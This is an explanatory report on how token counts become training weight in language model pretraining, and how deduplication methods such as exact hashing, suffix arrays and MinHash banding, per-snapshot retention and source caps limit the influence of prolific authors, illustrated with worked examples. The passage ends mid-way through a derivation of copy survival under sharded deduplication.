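# Deduplication, source caps and per-document weighting as limits on prolific authors in language model pretraining

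## How the amount of text becomes weight in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model. A developer gathers a large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjusts a neural network until it is good at predicting each piece of that text from what comes before. Nobody allots space in the corpus to individual writers, so someone who has put ten thousand pages on the web may have all of them included, and a press release reprinted by five hundred sites may appear five hundred times.

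Developers commonly remove duplicates, and some limit how much text one website may contribute. They could also weight the training so that a long document counts no more than a short one. Nobody designed these measures to limit the influence of prolific authors. Whether they do so anyway depends on how the amount of text becomes weight during training, which is mostly a matter of counting.

Training sets typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). A token, the unit in which a model takes in text, is a word or part of a word. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection trained its first open model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens, and the web portion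 began as 245 billion raw pages.

### From documents to one average

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) likens this to image classification, with the true next token as the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to lower the average loss.

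Documents vary in length, and padding the short ones to a fixed length would waste computation, so developers pack them together. They join the documents end to end, usually with a marker token after each, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a sequence length of 8. The first sequence holds 8 tokens of the first document, and the second holds that document's other 6 and the first 2 of the next. Continuing this way, the 31 tokens fill all but one position in four sequences, and three of the five documents are split across sequences.

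Those cuts deprive the model of some context, and Ding and colleagues propose a packing method that avoids the unnecessary ones. It adds at most 0.01% to the number of sequences, and it changes where a document's tokens sit in training but not how many there are. Under either method, the 14-token document supplies 14 of the 31 tokens and the 2-token document supplies 2.

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports a median document length of 244 tokens in a web corpus and 77,297 in a books corpus. *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings has 283,267 tokens, as many as about 1,160 median web pages, and is split into 35 fragments at a sequence length of 8,192. Reflection's engineers observed that one long document could dominate several adjacent batches, with periodic dips in the loss and spikes in the gradient. They now cut long documents at random points and scatter the pieces,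 which changes when a text appears in training but not how many of its tokens the model is trained on.

How the loss is averaged can also affect a token's weight. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a paper on models of speech tokens, explains that if each batch averages over its own N tokens, each token's loss has the coefficient 1/N, so a token counts for more in a batch with fewer tokens. This difference disappears when every batch has the same number of tokens, which fixed-length packing nearly guarantees.

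When batches contain different numbers of tokens, engineers treat the resulting difference in token weight as a bug. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes such a bug in Transformers, the company's widely used training library, which averaged the loss within each of several small batches and then averaged those results before each update. With one batch of 100 tokens and another of 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second. Hugging Face says the correct loss is the total over all the batches divided by the total number of non-padding tokens. The *Transformers documentation* now describes dividing by the number of predictions.

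With small exceptions, every token counts the same, so a text's weight is its length. Beam's training, for instance, skips the loss on the first token of each document, which reduces the weight of a 300-token text by a third of one percent and that of a long book by almost nothing.

### The weight-share formula

Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, write the training loss with an explicit weight on each token's term. In most training runs, every weight is 1. A weight of 0 removes the token's term from the loss, a weight between 0 and 1 has the effect of showing the token less often, and a weight above 1 has the effect of showing it more often. Changing the weights is therefore equivalent to changing the corpus, and one formula can describe both.

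An author's weight share is the fraction of the total training loss that comes from that author's tokens. Let c be the number of copies of a document that the developer keeps, ℓ its length in tokens, and w the weight of each of its tokens. Then:

> weight share of an author = Σ (c × ℓ × w) over the author's distinct documents ÷ Σ (c × ℓ × w) over all distinct documents in the corpus

(Strictly, this treats every token as equally hard to predict. The actual loss on a dull sentence is lower than on a surprising one.)

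Each of the practices changes a different part of the sum:

- Deduplication lowers c. If 500 copies of a text are in the raw crawl and the developer keeps one, c goes from 500 to 1.
- Per-document loss normalization changes w. Averaging the loss within each document first amounts to setting w to 1/ℓ, so that ℓ × w is 1 whether the document is a novel or a recipe.
- A limit on websites shortens the sum. Some of the author's documents drop out, and those that remain keep their full weight.

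A worked example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about a later stage of training, shows the choice behind w. One sequence has a total loss of 14 over 5 tokens and another has 19 over 10. Averaging over tokens, as standard pretraining does, gives 33/15, or 2.2, and the longer sequence supplies two thirds of the terms. Averaging within each sequence first gives (2.8 + 1.9)/2, or 2.35, and the two sequences count equally.

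The factor c also covers repetition that the developer chooses. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, describe data selection as giving each piece of text a whole number: 0 to drop it, 1 to keep it, more to repeat it. Beam's training made an average of 2.32 passes over code, 2.11 over science and technical text, 1.51 over English web pages and 0.71 over web pages in other languages. A token of someone's published code therefore had, on average, more than three times the weight of a token of someone's blog in Portuguese, regardless of how much either person wrote.

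The reason for giving every token the same weight is statistical. Helm and colleagues explain that with unlimited data and uniform weights, the best possible model reproduces the process that generated the text. If a few people generate a large part of the text, that model also reproduces their large share. A rule that limits their influence deliberately departs from the training objective.

The formula has no term for the author. An outside observer can define the set of an author's distinct documents, but the training code doesn't use it, and the data often lack the information needed to identify it. One corpus on Hugging Face has fields for each document's web address, token count, number of duplicates and the size of its cluster of near-identical texts, but none for its author. Beam's training data link every span of tokens to a source document, but not to an author.

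Some text models outside language model pretraining correct for wordy authors. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) presents a method for placing US senators on a political scale from their speeches. To separate verbosity from ideology, its expected word counts include a factor for each senator, the average length of that senator's documents divided by the average across senators. The correction made little difference to the main correlations. It was possible only because the data consisted of 19,009 documents by 99 identified people.

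### Caps and their units

In this report, a cap is any rule that makes weight grow more slowly, or stop growing, as the raw amount of text grows. Each cap limits the weight of a particular unit, which can be a string of characters, a document, a website or an author.

If an ordinary website has 1 million tokens and a giant one has 100 million, a hard limit of 10 million tokens per site cuts the giant site's weight from 100 times the ordinary site's to ten times. Pages beyond the limit add no weight. A discount that grows with volume, such as making weight proportional to the square root of the token count, gives the same ratio, but each additional page still adds some weight, though less than the one before. Equal weighting gives both sites the same total weight regardless of volume, but each token on the ordinary site then counts 100 times as much as a token on the giant one.

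The choice of unit matters at least as much as the choice of curve. If the giant's owner splits its text across a hundred domains of 1 million tokens each, each domain is ordinary in size, and all three rules again give the owner a hundred times the weight of an ordinary domain. A cap therefore limits only owners who can't or don't split their text across more units.

An author's share of a corpus grows more slowly than their output because new text also increases the corpus's total size. For example, an author with 25% of a corpus who doubles their output ends up with 40%, not 50%. This effect doesn't act as a cap on individuals in a corpus of trillions of tokens, where one person's text barely changes the total and doubling it almost doubles their share.

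### Four contributors

A small invented corpus can show how the units differ. It has 4,000,000 tokens, each with weight 1, and nothing has been removed from it yet.

| Contributor | Distinct texts | Copies of each | Tokens per text | Websites | Total tokens | Raw share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essayists, one essay each | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | left open | 2,000,000 | 50% |
| One blogger | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 25% |
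| One press release | 1 | 500 | 800 | 500 | 400,000 | 10% |
| One campaign, rewording a single message | 2,000 | 1 | 300 | 20 | 600,000 | 15% |

Each essayist has a share of 0.05%. The blogger has 500 times that, the campaign 300 times and the writer of the press release 200 times. The blogger's share comes from writing a million tokens of different material. The press release is shorter than a single essay, and all of its extra weight comes from copying. The campaign falls between the two, because its 2,000 texts all make the same point but are worded too differently for a character-by-character comparison to match them.

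The percentages are far too large for a whole corpus. A blogger with a million tokens would make up about 0.000004% of Beam's training data. The percentages are more plausible as shares of the text on one narrow subject, where a few hundred pages may be most of what exists. Real authorship is also skewed, rather than split between a thousand equal authors and three outliers.

The table lists text under its author, who isn't always the one who put it online. A publisher runs the site where the text appears, and a reposter copies text that someone else wrote. The blogger may be both author and publisher. The company behind the press release may have posted it once, with reposters making the other 499 copies. If so, the company's weight rose through decisions it didn't make. The campaign might own its 20 sites, or they might be forums where it has accounts, and the web addresses alone may not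 show which. These roles matter because a limit per website restricts publishers and reposters, but restricts an author only to the extent that the author stays on a limited number of sites.

### Weight share is not influence

A text's influence is the change it causes in a model's output. This influence probably rises with the amount of text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analyzed over 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behavior: a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and the similarity of its meaning to the context. The first two are calculated from counts in the training text, so a person who supplies more of that text has more effect on them.

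But influence need not be proportional to weight. The effect of repetition isn't linear, and texts of equal weight can move a model by unequal amounts. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far the update from each training example, all exactly 2,048 tokens long, moved the model's parameters toward their final values. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth of the examples to predict accounted for about 25% of the movement on a normalized scale, and the easiest fifth for about 15%. Near the end, about 8 to 10% of examples moved the parameters away from their final values. Distance between parameters is only a proxy for what a model says, so these figures don't measure influence on any particular answer, but they do show that a 25% share of the weight can't be assumed to give a 25%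 share of the influence.

Influence is also hard to add up. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing a text, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are separate interventions, and an estimate for one doesn't support a conclusion about another. They cite an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the 10% of documents that scored highest for causing toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and dropping half of all documents reduced it by only 33%. The scores of single documents also don't sum to the effect of a group, so deleting all thousand of the blogger's posts could change the model by more, or by less, than the sum of the thousand separate deletions.

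## Which texts count as copies: exact and near-duplicate matching

Deduplication lowers c, the number of copies of a text in the weight-share formula, but a program has to find the copies first. Of the 500 sites that carry a press release, some will reprint it character for character. Others will write their own headline, cut the last paragraph or put the text in the middle of a longer page. A matching rule has to distinguish these altered copies from different texts on the same subject, and any copy it misses keeps its full weight.

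### Addresses and whole documents

The rule that needs the least computation compares web addresses. Common Crawl publishes its archive in snapshots, each from a separate crawl, and the same page often appears in many of them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots. In one experiment, the team kept one document per address, which removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens they had at that stage. This limits the weight of a page that the crawler visits often. It does not remove the copies of the press release, because each of the 500 sites has its own address for it.

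The next rule compares whole documents by their hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always produce the same number, and different texts almost never do. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a corpus in the Nordic languages, uses a basic version of this method. The program goes through the documents in order and keeps a set of the hashes it has seen, so a repeated hash reveals a repeated document. Changing a single comma produces an unrelated hash, so only exact duplicates match. For the open model in *K2-V2* (2025), this step removed about 17% of the documents and left 40.2 billion.

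At that scale, even the hashes are hard to hold in memory, since 40 billion of them at 16 bytes each would fill 640 gigabytes. K2-V2's engineers instead used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each document, several hash functions each pick one position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. If all of a new document's positions are already 1, the program treats the document as a repeat. The filter catches every true repeat, but it can also wrongly flag a new document if earlier documents have set all of its bits.

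How much unique text a Bloom filter wrongly discards depends on its size. *FLUX* (2026) reports a corpus whose builders ran one Bloom filter over the word sequences of two crawls and discarded about 34% of the content. They tried six false-positive rates, from one in ten trillion to one in ten. Raising the rate a long way had little effect on what remained, but eventually the filter became too coarse and began removing unique text. These errors shouldn't favor any particular author, because the filter's bit positions don't depend on who wrote the text.

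The choice of what to hash affects how many of an author's documents are kept. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, note that the builders of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, hashed only the first 100 characters of each document. Under that rule, a reprint that opens with a new dateline counts as a new article. If a blogger opened every post with the same 100 characters, the rule would keep only one post.

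### Repeated passages

Some developers match smaller pieces. OSCAR, an early web corpus, was deduplicated by single lines, CC-100 by paragraphs, and C4, a widely used training corpus drawn from one Common Crawl snapshot, by windows of three lines. Penedo and colleagues tried two similar rules on FineWeb and adopted neither. Keeping one occurrence of every line removed 77.8% of the tokens, and keeping one occurrence of every three-line span, with all digits treated as equal, removed 80.9%.

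A rule based on lines or paragraphs depends on where the line breaks fall. Lee and colleagues instead looked for any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, wherever it starts. They joined the whole corpus into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which is a list of all the positions in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text starting at each. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that begin with the same string, such as "ana" and "anana", are always next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeated string.

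The threshold of 50 tokens is cautious. Repeated runs of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language, but Lee and colleagues inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental ones, and then doubled that length. At 50 tokens, repeated passages made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, although both corpora had already gone through some deduplication. One 61-word passage about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times in C4.

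Such passages survive document-level matching because they are often a small part of each page. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, give this as a reason for adding a 50-token rule on top of FineWeb, and add that one document may be assembled from pieces of several others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, found that a drop-down menu of months occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl, and that only exact substring matching had revealed it.

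The passage rule affects authors differently from the document rules. The blogger's posts all stay in the corpus, and only a repeated footer or biographical note is removed. A writer whom others quote at length loses most of those quotations, each of which had slightly increased the writer's weight. Lee and colleagues warn that text giving attribution often recurs across documents, so the rule may delete the attribution and leave the content. A model could then learn what someone wrote without learning who wrote it.

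### MinHash and banding

Exact matching misses reprints in which an editor has changed a few words. To find these, developers measure how similar two texts are, usually with Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct word sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either.

FineWeb compares documents by their five-word sequences. "The company will open a plant in May" has four of them, starting at "the", "company", "will" and "open". Replacing "plant" with "factory" changes the last three. The two sentences then share one of seven distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.14, although they differ in one word out of eight.

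Ten billion documents form about 50 quintillion pairs, far too many to compare directly. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each document with a short list of numbers called a signature. To compute each number, it applies a different hash function to all of the document's word sequences and keeps the smallest result. FineWeb uses 112 hash functions, so each signature has 112 numbers.

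Signatures are useful because the chance that two documents agree on any one of the 112 numbers is their Jaccard similarity, s. Each number is the smallest hash among a document's word sequences. Every distinct sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest hash. If the sequence that has it occurs in both documents, their minimums match, and otherwise they differ. The chance of a match is therefore the share of distinct sequences that occur in both documents, which is s.

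To avoid comparing signatures pair by pair, the program cuts each one into bands and looks only for documents with an identical band. FineWeb has 14 bands of 8 numbers, and Penedo and colleagues derive the odds of a match as follows:

1. Two documents agree on one number with probability s.
2. They agree on all 8 numbers in a band with probability s^8.
3. They fail to agree on any complete band with probability (1 − s^8)^14.
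4. They agree on at least one band, and so match, with probability 1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

The probability that a pair matches is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. The curve is steep but has no sharp cutoff, so a pair near the middle may or may not match, depending on which hash functions the program happened to use.

Other developers choose settings that make the probability of selecting a pair rise steeply at a different level of similarity, and many also check the pairs that banding selects. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual corpora, applies FineWeb's bands to sequences of five characters. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, uses fewer bands for a corpus of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918. The table gives the probability that banding selects a pair, calculated from the same formula.

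| Source | Sequences compared | Bands × numbers per band | Odds at s = 0.7 | Odds at s = 0.8 | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 5 words | 14 × 8 | 56% | 92% | None |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 5 characters | 14 × 8 | 56% | 92% | Estimated similarity above 0.8 |
| Kocur | 5 words | 8 × 8 | 38% | 77% | Similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 words | 450 × 20 | 30% | 99.5% | Similarity and edit similarity above 0.8 |

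Lee and colleagues used 9,000 numbers per document, which gives a much sharper cutoff. Penedo and colleagues chose 112 to save computing and storage, accepting more uncertainty near the threshold.

### Thirty changed words

Two 300-word web pages might differ in 30 words, a tenth of the text. Each page has 296 five-word sequences, assuming none repeats within the page.

Suppose first that the 30 words form one block, as when a site replaces a paragraph of a press release with its own. The block changes 34 sequences, the 30 that start within it and the four that start just before it. The pages share the other 262. Together they contain 296 + 296 − 262 = 330 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 262/330, or 0.79, and they match with a probability of about 91%.

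If the 30 changes are instead scattered at least five words apart, each one alters five sequences, or 150 in all. The pages then share 146 of the 446 sequences found in either page, which gives a similarity of 0.33. The probability of a match falls to about 0.2%.

A reader would consider the two texts in each pair the same. In the second pair, someone has replaced 30 words with synonyms, which takes a person a few minutes and a computer almost no time. Changing every fifth word, 60 in all, would leave the two texts with no five-word sequence in common and reduce their similarity to zero.

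Edit similarity would treat the two pairs alike. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. With 30 substitutions in 300 words, it is 0.9 whether the changes are together or scattered. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* includes an edit similarity check on tokens, but runs it only on pairs that MinHash has already proposed, because checking all pairs would be too slow. The check can therefore prevent the removal of distinct texts, but it can't find copies that MinHash missed, which would probably include the scattered pair.

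Shorter sequences reduce the effect of scattered changes on similarity. If every word had five letters, a changed word would alter 9 of about 1,800 five-character sequences, and the scattered pair would have a similarity of about 0.74 instead of 0.33. Under the rule in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, that pair would often become a candidate but then usually fall short of the required similarity of 0.8.

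Jaccard similarity also misses a text copied whole into a longer one. Suppose a site prints an 800-word press release, unchanged, in a 4,000-word roundup. The roundup contains all 796 of the release's sequences, but the two texts together have 3,996, so the similarity is 0.2 and the odds that MinHash matches them are below one in 25,000. The 50-token passage rule catches the copy because it needs only a long enough run of identical text.

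### Chains of matches

These odds apply to one pair of documents, but mass-produced text comes in larger groups. FineWeb's program links matches in chains, so if A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B share no band. It keeps one document per cluster.

A family of 2,000 pages contains about 2 million pairs. If every pair has a similarity of 0.33, as in the scattered example, and so a chance of about 0.2% of matching, there will be about 3,700 matches. That is an average of nearly four per page, but pages that have kept the same stretches of a common template tend to match each other in clumps, and some pages match nothing. Even so, deduplication removes many pages that would almost certainly have survived in a family of two.

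The number of matches falls quickly as similarity drops. At 0.2, the same family has about 72 expected matches, and each match can remove at most one page, so more than 1,900 of the 2,000 survive. At 0.1, the expected number of matches is below one. A site that generates thousands of pages from one template, changing a few words in each, therefore faces a stricter rule as it produces more. A campaign that writes each text afresh is barely affected at any volume.

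The largest clusters that researchers have found consist of templated text. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that 3.04% of C4's documents and 13.63% of RealNews's were near-duplicates. Most clusters in C4, 1.8 million of them, were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Much of the text was computer-generated and identical except for names, dates and products. For example, one page advertised flights from Halifax to Basel, and another used almost the same words for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. The web addresses with the most duplicates tended to belong to shops with many similar products in C4 and to content aggregators in RealNews.

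Larger clusters have turned up since. Zyphra, an AI company, found a cluster of about a million documents in DCLM, a widely used open corpus. Its example is a template question about whether a given website is safe or a scam.

### How much the rules find, and how much they leave

Published duplicate rates vary widely and are hard to interpret without the history of the data. C4's 3.04% counts the duplicates left in one snapshot after an earlier round of removal. K2-V2's 17% covers exact copies only, and FLUX's 34% covers two crawls together. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that FineWeb's MinHash setting removed 2.3% of 160 million PDF documents, mostly academic.

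A low removal rate may also mean that the rule missed duplicates. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, ran MinHash over several finished corpora to find duplicates that other methods had left. It would have removed 36% of the non-empty documents in Dolma, whose builders had used a Bloom filter for exact matches. It would have removed 85% of those in DCLM's own main corpus, but its builders had deduplicated the data in 100 separate parts, so many of these duplicates had never been compared with each other. It would have removed almost nothing from the official release of RefinedWeb, whose builders had used MinHash and suffix arrays.

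Near-duplicate matching also left copies in Kocur's smaller Polish corpus. MinHash removed 418 of the 298,102 documents, or 0.225% of the bytes. Many were the same scan uploaded three times or one newspaper issue catalogued under several identifiers. Kocur calls the figure a lower bound on duplication. His MinHash bands miss 23% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. They also miss two editions of one book when one is a clean transcription in modern spelling and the other is a scan in the old spelling, because the two share too few word sequences.

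He then ran a test that doesn't depend on Jaccard similarity. He set aside 2,944 documents for evaluation and measured the share of each one's five-word sequences that occurred anywhere in the training part. For 51 documents the share was at least 90%. These were newspaper issues under neighboring identifiers, with a similarity of about 0.75, just below his threshold, and books that two libraries had each scanned. He returned documents to the training part if at least half of their text was already there, and repeated the test until none were left to move. In total he returned 180 documents, about 6% of the sample. That is far above 0.225%, although some of the 6% may be ordinary reuse, such as a notice that ran in many issues, and a share measured against the whole corpus adds up small overlaps with many documents.

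The best evidence on reprints, which matter most for the press release, comes from newspapers. American local papers once took much of their content from wire services such as the Associated Press, and each paper cut the articles to fit its own pages. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) used these articles to build a test set in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*. Annotators went through every front-page article from 973 newspapers on a few randomly chosen days and grouped those that came from the same original. News goes stale quickly, so nearly all copies of an article appear within a day or two of each other, and the annotators could find them all.

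The copies shared little wording. Their average similarity on five-word sequences was 23%, and 19% of pairs shared no run of even ten words. FineWeb's rule would match a pair with 23% similarity about once in 9,000 tries, though the match rate across all pairs would be higher because many are well above the average. Silcock and colleagues compared hashing with a neural network that they had trained to give versions of the same article similar numerical representations. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the annotators and 0 is chance, hashing scored 73.7 and the network 91.5.

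Errors in reading the old scans account for part of this, so the study also ran both methods on about 13 million web news articles from C4, which don't have that problem. The network placed 902,019 articles in clusters of duplicates, and hashing placed 81,994. Among sampled clusters that only the network had found, 20% were mistakes, often updated versions of a story, compared with 44% of those that only hashing had found. The hashing rule was strict, with sequences of ten words and a threshold of 0.8. FineWeb's rule would have caught more, so the gap overstates what a current pipeline misses, but it suggests that edited reprints commonly get through.

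Loosening the bands catches more copies but also produces more false matches. On a corpus of 10 million newspaper articles, Silcock and colleagues used 15 bands of 2 numbers, which catches a pair with a similarity of 0.23 more than half the time. The average group then had 11.55 copies, against 6.3 in the hand-labeled data, probably because chance matches had linked unrelated articles. An author can lose an article this way even if nobody copied it. The network's groups averaged 6.41 copies, and it needed under 12 hours on a single graphics card. Learned representations also make it possible to match texts by meaning, which raises different problems.

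### The four contributors after matching

Suppose that matching finds all 500 copies of the press release in the invented corpus of 4,000,000 tokens, and the developer keeps one (other rules are possible). This cuts the release from 400,000 tokens to 800 and the corpus to 3,600,800. Nothing else is removed, because the essays and the blogger's posts are all different texts, and the campaign's 2,000 messages are assumed to have similarities well below 0.2.

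| Contributor | Tokens before | Share before | Tokens after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essayists | 2,000,000 | 50% | 2,000,000 | 55.5% |
| One blogger | 1,000,000 | 25% | 1,000,000 | 27.8% |
| One press release | 400,000 | 10% | 800 | 0.02% |
| One campaign | 600,000 | 15% | 600,000 | 16.7% |

The press release now takes up less than half as much of the corpus as a single essay, which is right for its length. That result depends on finding nearly every copy. If sites had edited 100 of the 500 copies so heavily that they matched no others, 101 copies would remain and make up 2.2% of the corpus, about a hundred times the share in the table.

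The same shift appears in real newspaper data. In *Newswire*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024) applied their network to 138 million front-page articles from 1878 to 1977 and found 2.7 million different wire articles, which newspapers had printed about 32 million times. Wire copy therefore made up 23% of the articles, but makes up under 3% once each article is counted once. A model trained on the raw scans would have learned disproportionately from a few wire services, and deduplication removes most of that imbalance.

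The weight that copies lose goes to everyone else in proportion to what they already had. If a developer removes a fraction d of the tokens, the share of an author who loses nothing grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d). In the example this factor is 1.11, so each essayist's share rises from 0.050% to 0.056% and the blogger's rises by 2.8 percentage points. The blogger still has 500 times the weight of an essayist. At FLUX's removal rate of 34%, the factor would be about 1.5.

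Removing copies thus raises the share of people who write many different texts. It caps the weight of each text but not the number of different texts one person can contribute. Another 500 reprints of the press release would now add nothing to its weight, provided that they matched, while a thousand more posts would take the blogger from 27.8% of the corpus to 43.5%.

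## How many copies are kept

Matching sorts documents into clusters of copies. The developer then chooses a retention rule, which determines how many copies from each cluster stay in the corpus or how much weight they carry. In the last example, the press release fell from 400,000 tokens to 800 because the developer kept one copy. With the same matching, other published rules would have given it the weight of 8 or 50 copies.

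Deduplication involves a matching step, which determines the texts a cap covers, and a retention rule, which sets how high the cap is. Common deduplication software combines the two, finding a cluster and deleting all but one of its members in a single pass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their program, written at the Chinese technology company Tencent, counts every copy of a passage, then uses a formula to set how many to keep.

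### One copy per corpus or one per snapshot

The strictest common rule is to keep one copy of each text in the whole corpus. *K2-V2* began with this rule, comparing documents across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and a set of curated sources. It preferred curated sources to web pages and recent pages to old ones, whereas Hugging Face's program for FineWeb chooses a copy at random. The choice hardly affects the text's weight, but it affects whose version the model is trained on. Many small clusters in K2-V2's data were successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated for years, and normally only the latest would be kept.

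FineWeb has a looser rule. It keeps one document per cluster within each of 96 snapshots and never compares one snapshot with another. A press release on 500 sites is reduced to one copy per snapshot, but if it stays online and the crawler visits it in 90 snapshots, 90 copies can remain. The maximum number of copies is therefore the number of snapshots, and a text that stays online for years on one site can have as many copies as a text on 500 sites.

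The number of copies left under this rule surprised some of FineWeb's users. On the dataset's discussion page, egor-pakhomov reported in *Simple exact deduplication removes 2/3 of data* that removing exact duplicates cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 5 trillion. In *Most of the data is duplicated?*, underspirit found that only 25% of the documents remained after the same step on FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that Hugging Face selected for educational value. According to a reply in that thread, about 1.28 billion documents contained 324 million different texts, an average of about four copies of each.

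If every text has four copies, an average of four doesn't change anyone's share of the weight. The rule matters because texts differ in how long they stay online. A blog deleted after a month may appear in one snapshot, while a government site with stable pages may appear in all 96. Per token written, the government site then has 96 times the blog's weight.

Hugging Face defended the leftover copies as a "natural upsampling" that gives a better model than repeating a fully deduplicated corpus evenly. egor-pakhomov replied that the company could publish each text once, with a column showing the number of repetitions. That would let users restore the same weights without downloading three times the data.

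### FineWeb's test of the two rules

*FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online account of the project, reports that the team at first assumed more deduplication is always better, but decided to keep the repeats after an experiment.

Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens of lightly filtered text. They ran MinHash over all the snapshots together, starting with the newest and removing from each older one any text that matched a snapshot they had already processed. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained. They then trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks, mostly of common-sense reasoning and general knowledge. Models trained on the deduplicated corpus scored little better than those trained on the original and far below those trained on RefinedWeb, an older web corpus.

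To find out why, they examined one of the oldest snapshots, from late 2013. Global removal had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and discarded about 460 billion. They deduplicated the discarded part by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on text from each part. The model trained on the discarded text did better. When they looked at the kept text, they found that it had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and broken formatting.

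FineWeb deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of these tokens scored as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. Also removing repeated web addresses or lines across all the snapshots lowered the scores.

They attribute most of the benefit to removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents that appear in every snapshot. Further removal from clusters with fewer than about 100 members, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. A page from 2013 that matches nothing in any later snapshot often disappeared from the web soon afterwards, and many such pages were junk.

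The global rule kept a copy of each of the better pages of 2013 in a later snapshot, but it changed the proportions of the corpus. Cutting the corpus from 20 trillion tokens to 4 trillion multiplies the share of a page with one copy by five. If a page goes from 90 copies to one, its share falls by a factor of 18. The experiment therefore compared two weightings of much the same text, and the weighting that favored long-lived pages performed better.

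It is unclear how far this result extends. Hugging Face suggested that the effect might shrink as filters improve, because a good filter removes the short-lived junk anyway. A later test on FineWeb-Edu is consistent with this. Removing near-duplicates across snapshots cut the dataset to about 200 billion tokens, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the result for 350 billion tokens performed no better or worse than one trained on the version with copies.

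That test was a mild one, though, as the two models may have read quite similar mixtures. A run of 350 billion tokens on 200 billion tokens of distinct text has to repeat some of it, and 43% of what the model reads is repetition. If every text in the full 1.3-trillion-token version had the same number of copies, a random sample of 350 billion tokens would be about 50% repetition.

Small samples also make copies hard to notice. A 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu has only 4.12% exact duplicates, although the full dataset has about 75%. Penedo and colleagues simulated 100 identical snapshots and found almost no repeats in a sample of a billion tokens, but most documents appeared several times in a sample of a trillion. On average, sampling doesn't change a page's share of the weight. A page with 90 copies is still 90 times as likely as a page with one copy to supply any given document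 in the sample, even if the sample rarely includes it twice.

### Removal within shards

The third rule arose because a suffix array of an entire web corpus takes too much memory to build. Engineers instead split the corpus into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, so two copies in different shards are both kept.

Wang and colleagues worked out how many copies this leaves. In their model, each copy lands in one of N shards at random, and a copy survives only if it is alone. If two or more copies land in the same shard, the program deletes all of them. For a text with C copies:

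1. Take any one copy. Each of the other C − 1 copies misses its shard with probability 1 − 1/N.
2. All of them miss it, and the copy survives, with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1).
3. Each of the C copies has this same chance, so on average C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1) survive.

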